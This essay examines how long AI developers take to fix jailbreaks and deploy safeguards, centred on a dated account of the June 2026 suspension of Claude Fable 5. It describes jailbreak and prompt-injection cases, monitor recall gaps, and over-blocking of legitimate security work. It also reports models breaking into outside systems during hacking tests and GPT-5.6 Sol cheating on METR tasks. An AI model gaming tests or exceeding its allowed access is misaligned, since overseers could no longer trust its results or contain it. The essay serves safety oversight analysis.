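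According to Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, adjusting a classifier without major changes to the system "can often be done in 1-10 days", while fixing a fundamental weakness may require new defensive techniques or a redesign, which takes weeks to months. The choice of repair and its timing depend on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what the repair would cost, and how much it would inconvenience legitimate users. The time ranges are planning figures, and "often" implies that some adjustments may take much longer. A repair of 1–10 days is well within the one month that Clymer and colleagues assumed a developer would need to correct a rising risk, but one that takes weeks to months may not be.

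Whether a quick repair is worth much depends on how soon somebody finds the next jailbreak. Suppose an attacker starts searching as soon as the developer fixes the previous jailbreak, and the developer hears of each new one immediately. Over a long period, the share of time in which a working jailbreak exists is:

share of time exposed = F / (F + J)

where F is the average time to fix and J is the average time to find the next jailbreak. The values below are invented.

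| Repair | F | J | Share of time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jailbreak at a time, in 5 days | 5 days | 1 day | 83% |
| One jailbreak at a time, in 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 50% |
| Whole class, in 30 days | 30 days | 300 days | 9% |

If experts can find a variation in a day, cutting the time to fix from five days to one still leaves users of the model exposed half the time. The slowest repair in the table gives the best protection because it makes the next search take much longer. A developer can block the reported jailbreak at once and then work on the class it belongs to. If attackers keep their jailbreaks secret, F must also include the time before the developer hears of them, which could easily be the largest part.

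### Retraining from a few examples

Rapid response is an attempt to block a whole class of jailbreaks almost as quickly as a single jailbreak can be patched. The defender takes a few examples of a new attack, generates many variations, and retrains a classifier on them. Anthropic's classifiers suit this approach because their training data is already mostly synthetic. Anthropic says it writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which Claude uses to generate many sample requests and answers. Automated steps then translate the samples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. When a new kind of attack appears, engineers can change the list or add a jailbreak style, then retrain the classifier. A fixed set of harmless requests in the training data helps keep the new classifier from blocking too much.

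On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, classifiers trained this way cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant, and the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known and some aimed specifically at classifiers, but they were limited to attacks that the designers could generate. In the public challenge, human participants cleared all the questions within a week, partly by combining several techniques.

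The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained weekly also did poorly against unfamiliar automated attacks. Retraining from examples therefore seems likely to work well against variations on a known technique but poorly against a new one, at least until someone reports it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper are more optimistic. They argue that developers could fix jailbreaks promptly if they chose to, citing methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

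Fast fixes can also inconvenience ordinary users. After the Amazon report on Fable 5, Anthropic's new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. A developer can close almost any jailbreak within an hour by blocking the whole subject, so a fix time is easier to interpret if the developer also publishes the change in wrongful refusals.

### A repair in one business day

AI systems that browse the web or read a user's files face a related attack called prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in that material to try to make the system follow them instead of the user's. The victim is usually the user, so these flaws are more like ordinary security bugs than most jailbreaks are, and vendors may be more willing to discuss the fixes.

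In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer and visit websites for its user. According to OpenAI, CAISI found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

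The one-day figure counts from when CAISI reported the working attack, but CAISI had known of the flaws for longer. It first thought they were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, then found that combining them with a prompt-injection attack worked about half the time. OpenAI doesn't say when CAISI first noticed the flaws, when it reported the attack, or which part of the attack the fix blocked. Blocking any one step would have stopped the attack, so fixing an ordinary software flaw may have been enough, even if the agent remained open to other hidden instructions.

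One success that a vendor chose to publicise shows that a jailbreak can be fixed in a day when the report comes from a trusted partner with a working demonstration and a direct line to the engineers. Few outside researchers have all of those advantages, and one selected case can't show how long fixes typically take.

Comparing successive system cards is another, indirect way to date a repair. One of OpenAI's tests measures how well models resist known prompt injections that arrive through connectors, the links between a model and outside services. In the card of 23 April 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. In the card of 9 July, it lists GPT-5.5 at 1.000, with the scores for the three older models unchanged. OpenAI uses recent versions of older models for such comparisons, so it may have repaired the weakness in GPT-5.5 after release, within 77 days of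 launch. The change could also come from a different test run, since OpenAI warns that the scores vary.

A perfect score covers only the attacks in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored perfectly against attacks through connectors, but scored 0.910 on a harder set of closely related attacks aimed at web search and function calling.

### Why severity has to come with the fix time

The median time to fix a jailbreak can rise even when a developer gets faster, because it depends on the mix of minor and severe reports. Suppose a developer receives 90 minor reports in a year, each fixed in 2 days, and 10 severe ones, each fixed in 60. The median is 2 days. The next year it receives 20 minor reports, again fixed in 2 days, and 30 severe ones, fixed in 30. The median rises to 30 days, although the developer has halved its response time for severe jailbreaks and is no slower on minor ones. A company could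 also lower its median without fixing anything faster, by inviting many trivial reports.

Until 2026, developers had no common scale for sorting jailbreaks by severity. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed four criteria for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic published a fuller draft, with scoring rules for each criterion, after Fable 5 returned to service in July.

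- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score goes to one that produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as merely informational.
- Breadth of capability gain is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
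- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, scores zero.

The four scores add up to an initial level from 0 to 4: informational, low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it.

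A table of fix times sorted by these severity levels would be far more useful than a single median, but a jailbreak's score under the draft can change over time. A secret jailbreak becomes more severe when somebody posts it online. Severity can also fall, as in Anthropic's hypothetical example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. That jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A fair comparison would record the level on the days of the report and the fix.

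Reviewers may also raise a jailbreak's severity level because a fix is unlikely soon. This makes sense for setting priorities, but it makes measuring response times by severity partly circular. Jailbreaks that are slow to fix will tend to move into the higher levels, making severe jailbreaks look slower to fix than they otherwise would.

The draft also leaves the developer to grade its own jailbreaks. Gleave and Barton-Cooper welcome the scale but point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave and Barton-Cooper want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. A company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and published statistics would show how often this happened. The scale is an early draft and covers only cyber jailbreaks, so biology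 jailbreaks would need a separate scale.

### Proposals for a shared reporting system

Software companies once argued with researchers over secrecy in much the same way. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher keeps a flaw private for a limited period, often a few months, while the vendor repairs it, so no vendor can keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has taken in reports, passed them to every affected vendor and helped arrange publication after a fix.

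Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities, and grade severity by a common standard. It would then tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time and set a deadline for repairs. Its most useful contribution to measuring the lag would be publishing the number of jailbreaks, their severity and the time to fix for each model. In the meantime, they want companies to publish their grading rules and narrow their confidentiality agreements, so that researchers can describe findings in general terms after the repair and warn other developers.

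Parts of this already exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified in June that it had set up a way for its members to share information (Meserole, 2026). Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, is not a member, so the others could learn of a jailbreak that affects several companies' models while SpaceXAI does not.

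Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Much of this disagreement comes from the distinction between instances and classes. Gleave and Barton-Cooper are right that a developer can often block a reported technique (an instance) quickly, and Google is right that removing the weakness behind it (the class) may take far longer. Companies still need a way to receive reports, because they need to know about a weakness however long the repair takes.

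A patch to ordinary software usually removes the flaw, so publishing the details afterwards does limited harm to people who have installed it. A fixed publication deadline is harder to defend when a developer has blocked only one version of a jailbreak, because the details could help an attacker build the next. The clearinghouse would therefore do better to publish dates and severity on schedule and withhold the method until variations also fail.

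Companies may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars quoted in the essay warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's dangers could help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives developers a reason not to acknowledge reports. A public table of slow repairs would add to that risk. FLARE-AI depends on voluntary participation, and the developers with the worst repair times have the least reason to take part. The essay suggests that an independent record could eventually give regulators a basis for mandatory repair deadlines. Those deadlines would also have to distinguish between fixing a single instance of a jailbreak and fixing the whole class, or companies could meet them by blocking one wording at a time.

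## A dated case, the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Developers rarely publish the dates needed to calculate how long a repair took. Many events in the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 can be dated because the US government was involved, and news of calls, deadlines and letters reached the press within a day or so. But nobody has published the dates when Anthropic heard of the jailbreak and when its repair was ready, so the repair time can't be calculated.

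### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners, on Tuesday 9 June. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms had red-teamed the models for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

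Within two days, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and obtained harmful cyber and chemistry material. Anthropic replied that the posted examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, were also testing the model that week and found their own bypass. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy did so the same day. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios'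 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

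The shutdown is the most precisely dated event in the episode. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model last replied at 9:57 p.m. and was unavailable by 9:59, more than four and a half hours after the directive arrived.

### When did anyone first report the finding?

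The earliest dated report to anyone is Jassy's, on 11 June. Anthropic probably heard of it earlier. On 15 June, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that it was unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic. On 18 June, Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon had "promptly notified" Anthropic, apparently before Jassy's call, but gave no date.

Amazon probably reported the finding between 9 and 12 June, since it was testing a newly released model and Anthropic had reviewed a report by the evening of 12 June. That uncertainty of up to three days matters little for a three-week repair but a great deal for a four-day one.

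Some officials may also have known before Jassy called. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon hasn't confirmed this.

An administration official suggested an even earlier starting point for the lag, telling Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports Anthropic's reply that the government had explicitly approved the release. Anthropic had warned at launch that no model was likely to resist every jailbreak. But if the lag were measured from a general warning, every model would have a lag before anyone found a specific weakness.

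### The dates and the intervals

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June. By 16 June the talks had stalled, though they later resumed. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general access the next day.

| Interval | From | To | Days |
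|---|---|---|---|
| Release to earliest dated report of Amazon's finding | 9 June | 11 June | 2 |
| Release to suspension | 9 June | 12 June | 3 |
| Earliest dated report to suspension | 11 June | 12 June | 1 |
| Suspension to partial return of Mythos 5 | 12 June | 26 June | 14 |
| Suspension to lifting of controls | 12 June | 30 June | 18 |
| Lifting of controls to general access | 30 June | 1 July | 1 |
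| Suspension to general access | 12 June | 1 July | 19 |
| Earliest dated report to general access | 11 June | 1 July | 20 |
| Release to general access with the new safeguard | 9 June | 1 July | 22 |

Press accounts of the same events therefore give different durations without being wrong. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) describes a 20-day showdown, which fits a count from Jassy's call, while Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

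### What filled the 19 days

Anthropic spent part of the time on engineering. It trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon had reported, but hasn't said when it finished. A US official told Axios that the company came to Washington wanting to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning. The government testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency (NSA) both said the changes weren't good enough, and Anthropic made more.

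Suppose, for illustration, that the first version was ready on 15 June and the agencies accepted a later one on 25 June. Counting from 11 June, the fix would have taken 4 days by Anthropic's judgement and 14 by the government's. The remaining 6 days before Fable 5's return would have been spent on neither engineering nor testing. This timeline is one of many compatible with Anthropic's 2025 estimate that it could often adjust a classifier in 1–10 days.

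The heads of various agencies gave their approval gradually during the government's review. One source told Axios that Washington had involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue, and thought it had also moved faster than expected.

Negotiation took time too. DW reports that before the controls were lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. A developer doesn't need these commitments to block a jailbreak, though they may be sensible. Distrust made agreement harder, as officials were already unhappy that Anthropic had given a foreign telecommunications company access to Mythos, and they disliked its choice of an outside expert to review Amazon's report.

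Officials may have had a second security concern. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. If this concern contributed to the suspension, improving Fable 5's classifiers could not have resolved it.

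The order in which the models returned also suggests that the classifier didn't determine the dates. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, yet it returned five days earlier. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes a letter in which Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" in place for certain trusted partners. The main safeguard for those partners was presumably control over who could use the model.

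Taking a model offline also removes the usual reason to hurry. With Fable 5 switched off, nobody could misuse it while the agencies deliberated. If it had stayed online, Anthropic might have put a crude block in place within hours and refined it later. Outside testing stopped too, including the run that Hall reported.

### The fix and its price

Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies only to the specific technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. It gave no figure for variations on the technique, so those variations may still work.

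When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could do everything Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. An attacker could therefore get the same help from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards stop the request. The new classifier probably helps more with harder tasks that Fable 5 can do but Opus 4.8 can't.

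Anthropic did not report how much the new classifier raised the rate of false alarms. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, users complained of tighter restrictions on coding and blocked questions about basic biology. Without false-alarm rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the 99% came from recognising the technique and how much from blocking more requests of every kind.

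CAISI's view is known only second-hand. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI rejected Anthropic's first changes. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong overall but had one gap that the government insisted on closing. A measured result, such as how many hours CAISI's testers spent without finding a serious jailbreak, would be more useful than either account.

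### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government's case rested on the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 gave the public the same underlying model as Mythos, which officials considered more dangerous than any other model on the market. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* summarises the reasoning that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, the NSA examined Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove the guardrails.

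Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to the company denied this. If Sacks is right, Anthropic might not have fixed the jailbreak without the government's intervention, which would have left no repair time to measure.

Anthropic argued that Amazon had obtained nothing new. Anthropic reran the work on other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's statement of 12 June did not mention. All eight models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

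This is good evidence that Amazon's results would have given an attacker little extra help, but weaker evidence about how the technique might have performed on harder targets. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* says that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. A more decisive test would apply the technique to code in which Mythos 5 can find serious flaws and weaker models can't. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe such a test.

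Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and wrote the essay, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She concluded that there had been no bypass, because the model had found flaws, repaired them and tested the repairs, which is what defenders need every day. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

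Anthropic doesn't go quite that far. It accepts that the technique unlocked something its classifiers were supposed to block, but places it in the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution. Moussouris thinks Anthropic should not have blocked such work in the first place. She predicted that any fix would only weaken the model for defence, and in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* she argues that the new false alarms proved her right. They do support her point about the harm to defensive work. The 99% figure is harder to reconcile with her claim that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed", unless reworded versions of the technique soon get through.

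About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models could do similar work, which they were well placed to judge. But Moussouris, one of the signatories, notes that the others hadn't read Amazon's report, so their signatures add little support to her assessment of it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier took the opposite view. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) points out that the guardrails were meant to prevent cyberattacks and that someone bypassed them within days. His short post doesn't cover how much the bypass would help an attacker. Still, if a user gets something the developer chose to block, the block has failed, even if the result is harmless.

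### One set of dates, several lags

Each reading implies a different test of a working safeguard. The lags below run from the public release on 9 June.

| Reading | Test of a working safeguard | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Government, judged by its decision | Agencies are satisfied enough to lift the controls | 21 days, to 30 June |
| Government, judged by its reported demand | Nobody can bypass the guardrails | No end date |
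| Anthropic | No universal jailbreak found | None up to 30 June |
| Moussouris | The model still helps defenders and withholds serious attack capabilities | None arising from Amazon's report |
| Schneier, applied to Amazon's technique | A known bypass no longer works | At most 22 days, to 1 July |
| Schneier, applied to Pliny's claim | A known bypass no longer works | Unknown, with no published fix date |

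The second row is based on press accounts, cited by Herrera and Nolan, that officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. No developer, including Anthropic, has met that standard, and the government lifted the controls anyway. Under Anthropic's test there was no lag, because the safeguards had passed it before launch and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by 30 June. By that test, the new classifier improved a safeguard that already worked.

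The length of exposure may be more useful than any of these lags for estimating harm. The public could use Fable 5 with the old classifier for about three days, from release to suspension. Those three days are the relevant period whether the repair took four days or nineteen, and they matter only if the technique gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

One case is enough to show that time offline can be a poor measure of repair time, but not to estimate how often a jailbreak leads to a suspension. Even if suspensions occurred at random and at a steady rate, observing one in a given period would be consistent with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6 per period, at 95% confidence.

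There is no reason to think the case is typical. It became public after a chief executive mentioned a finding on an unrelated call, when relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. By 12 June, Anthropic had received other reports of potential jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it judged harmless or minor. Estimating a typical repair time would require data on reports like these, but nobody has published how many there were, when they arrived or whether Anthropic fixed them.

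## What system cards show about safeguards at release

For most models, unlike Fable 5, the main public record of the safeguards is the system card, which developers usually publish on release day. Developers repeatedly report in these cards that the required safeguards were ready in time, so the recorded lag is zero or negative. The policies behind the cards make any other result unlikely.

### How a threshold triggers safeguards

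OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023 and defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

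A model that OpenAI rates High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI staff describe the safeguards in an internal report, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI publishes a summary in the system card.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties capability thresholds to sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says that, as of October 2025, the policy had come into force mainly to deal with serious misuse by people. The policy's third version is looser. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from the critic Nathan Calvin that this version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop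 when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A more flexible policy allows a positive lag, which a policy forbidding release without adequate safeguards would rule out on paper, so outsiders have more reason to check for one.

The thresholds don't cover every danger. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, lists the report's threat models as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Hacking by malicious users isn't on the list, although it was the main reason Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. There is therefore no declared threshold date from which to measure that model's lag.

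### What developers declared

Anthropic and OpenAI first declared these levels for biology in 2025, both as a precaution. They had not shown that their models would help a novice make a weapon, but they could not rule it out.

OpenAI dates its first High model in cybersecurity, the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, to February 2026. A news summary titled *GPT-5.4 System Card* describes GPT-5.4, launched on 5 March, as OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability. The first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, came out seven months after GPT-5.3-Codex.

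| Model | Release | Level declared | Safeguards and outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025, public | AI Safety Level 3, mainly for biological weapons | Classifiers on requests and answers; bounty for outside researchers |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025, public | High, biology and chemistry | Refusal training, monitoring and account bans; tests by the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI |
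| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026, public | High, cyber | Refusal training, classifiers and later checks for misuse |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026, public | High, cyber | The same approach, extended to a general-purpose model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, partners only | No cyber level | Access limited to defensive security work |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026, public | High, cyber | Strengthened versions of the same layers; UK institute tested an earlier configuration |
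| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026, public | No cyber level | Cyber and biology classifiers; bounty, government and private red-teaming |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026, public | High, cyber and biology | New classifiers that read the model's internal activity; tests by the UK institute and four private firms |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026, public | Critical, cyber | More robust refusals, with stricter limits for risky accounts; tests by four private firms and SecureBio |

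Measured from release to the developer's own declaration that its safeguards were adequate, no public release in the table has a positive lag.

### Why the recorded lag is usually zero

A developer that follows such a policy decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and then whether the safeguards are good enough, before releasing it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the release. The lag from release to safeguards can therefore be positive only if the developer breaks its policy or makes a mistake.

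The developer also has a lot of discretion in deciding when a model has crossed a threshold. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based a capability decision in its February 2026 risk report mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Its models had saturated most of the relevant tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. Surveying people who use a model all day is sensible when tests are no longer informative, but another 16 people could have given a different answer.

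METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it at least partly disagrees about Anthropic's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it. METR published this view on 5 November, 113 days later. The threshold concerns AI systems that automate AI research, not misuse, but a late judgement about misuse would distort the record in the same way.

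Developers can also change their thresholds. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a developer raises a threshold, a model that would have needed stronger safeguards under the old one may no longer need them. An existing lag would then disappear from the record even though no safeguard had improved.

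OpenAI's definition of Critical also leaves room for judgement, in words such as "many" and "hardened". In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gained partial control over well-defended software but never built a complete working attack, so OpenAI rated it High. According to OpenAI, Astra did build one, breaking out of a browser after 29 hours of unaided work. The browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

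Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had Astra attack real software and hardware. Astra succeeded in 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Critical rating is therefore based mostly on OpenAI's own experiments. OpenAI may have erred on the side of caution, which would burden legitimate users somewhat but wouldn't hide a lag in safeguards.

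### Models that staff use first

Internal use starts before the dates in the table. The August risk report covers an internal-only model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, that is slightly more capable than Mythos 5 but would not appear in a table of releases. Mowshowitz reports Calvin's complaint that the separate compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its scaling policy is weaker and has no binding rules on internal deployment.

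Unreleased models can affect people outside the company that develops them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that ship with released versions. Safeguards meant to stop malicious users might not have prevented these break-ins, but a lag measured from release would exclude the period in which they happened.

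OpenAI's Critical level closes some of this gap because it requires protection during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. The ability existed before some of the required controls did. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller runs on 1 September.

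This suggests an internal lag of at least three weeks for some of the work, compared with −2 days for the public release. The figure is rough because OpenAI had first paused training for another reason. It wanted to make its training infrastructure more secure after agents running one of its hacking tests compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Older models that nobody flagged

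A threshold date records when a developer noticed an ability, and an earlier model may already have had it. Suppose a developer releases a model in January that can do something dangerous, but the developer's tests miss it. In April, the developer uses better tests, finds the ability in its next model, and releases that model the same day with a classifier to block the dangerous use. The system card would show no lag, even though the public had the ability for three months without the classifier.

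The crossing date is interval-censored, meaning it is known only to fall between the last model that was truly below the threshold and the first one found above it. For OpenAI's Critical cyber level, that interval looks short. OpenAI rated Sol below Critical on 9 July and concluded 28 days later, on 6 August, that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra. But the interval is that short only if Sol really was below Critical. A failed attempt to build an attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because more computing time or better tools might have produced a different result.

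Outside testers have the same difficulty. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies, that METR did not consider its estimate of the model's ability robust.

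### The nine weeks before Fable 5

Mythos Preview had a restricted release on 7 April 2026, and Fable 5 made the same class of ability available to the general public on 9 June. This 63-day wait is one of the few positive intervals in the record.

During those nine weeks, partners were using the capability, but Anthropic lacked a way to open it to everyone without also giving criminals a powerful hacking tool. It then released Fable 5 with classifiers meant to solve that problem. The nine weeks therefore measure the lag between the capability and the stronger safeguards that general access requires. Limiting access to partners was itself a safeguard, in place from the first day.

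This interval is also harder to manipulate than a declared threshold. It starts and ends on dates when people gained access to a model, and waiting presumably cost Anthropic sales. Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the company's commercially costly safety decisions. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, without specifying which.

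Different choices of start and end dates give longer waits.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, 7 April | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 63 |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, 7 April | Fable 5's return after the suspension, 1 July | 85 |
| Staff begin to use Mythos Preview, 24 February | Public release of Fable 5, 9 June | 105 |
| Restricted release of Mythos Preview, 7 April | More precise biology safeguards for Fable 5, 7 August | 122 |

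The bottom row stretches the idea, since Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of hacking and not biology.

Anthropic released a different model at the end of the 63 days, so some of that time may have gone into finishing the model rather than the safeguards. METR found that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, generally did better on the 38 tasks than an early version of Mythos Preview. If the classifiers had been ready on 15 May, for example, safeguards would account for only 38 of the 63 days. Anthropic hasn't published the date the classifiers first passed their tests.

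Astra's holding period was shorter. OpenAI released it 28 days after first reaching a conclusion about its hacking ability. OpenAI gave no original release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for the most advanced cyber work, with more defenders to follow.

### What "in place" means

System cards usually report that a safeguard is running, but running safeguards can offer very different levels of protection. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 a monitor that first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or hacking, then passes suspicious material to a second AI model that decides whether to block it. OpenAI tested the monitor by measuring its recall, the share of harmful examples it catches.

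| What the monitor checked | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Model's answers | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

GPT-5.6 launched with a declared level of High in both biology and cyber, but the monitor missed about 1 in 19 of the biology examples and nearly 1 in 5 of the cyber examples. Both safeguards were in place on 9 July, and OpenAI judged both sufficient.

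If the cyber monitor's checks on requests and answers made independent mistakes, it would miss only about 5% of harmful exchanges (0.251 × 0.202), and its overall recall would be about 95%. Its actual recall is 80.6%, barely better than checking the answers alone. Assuming all the figures come from the same set of examples, the two checks mostly miss the same cases, so using both adds little.

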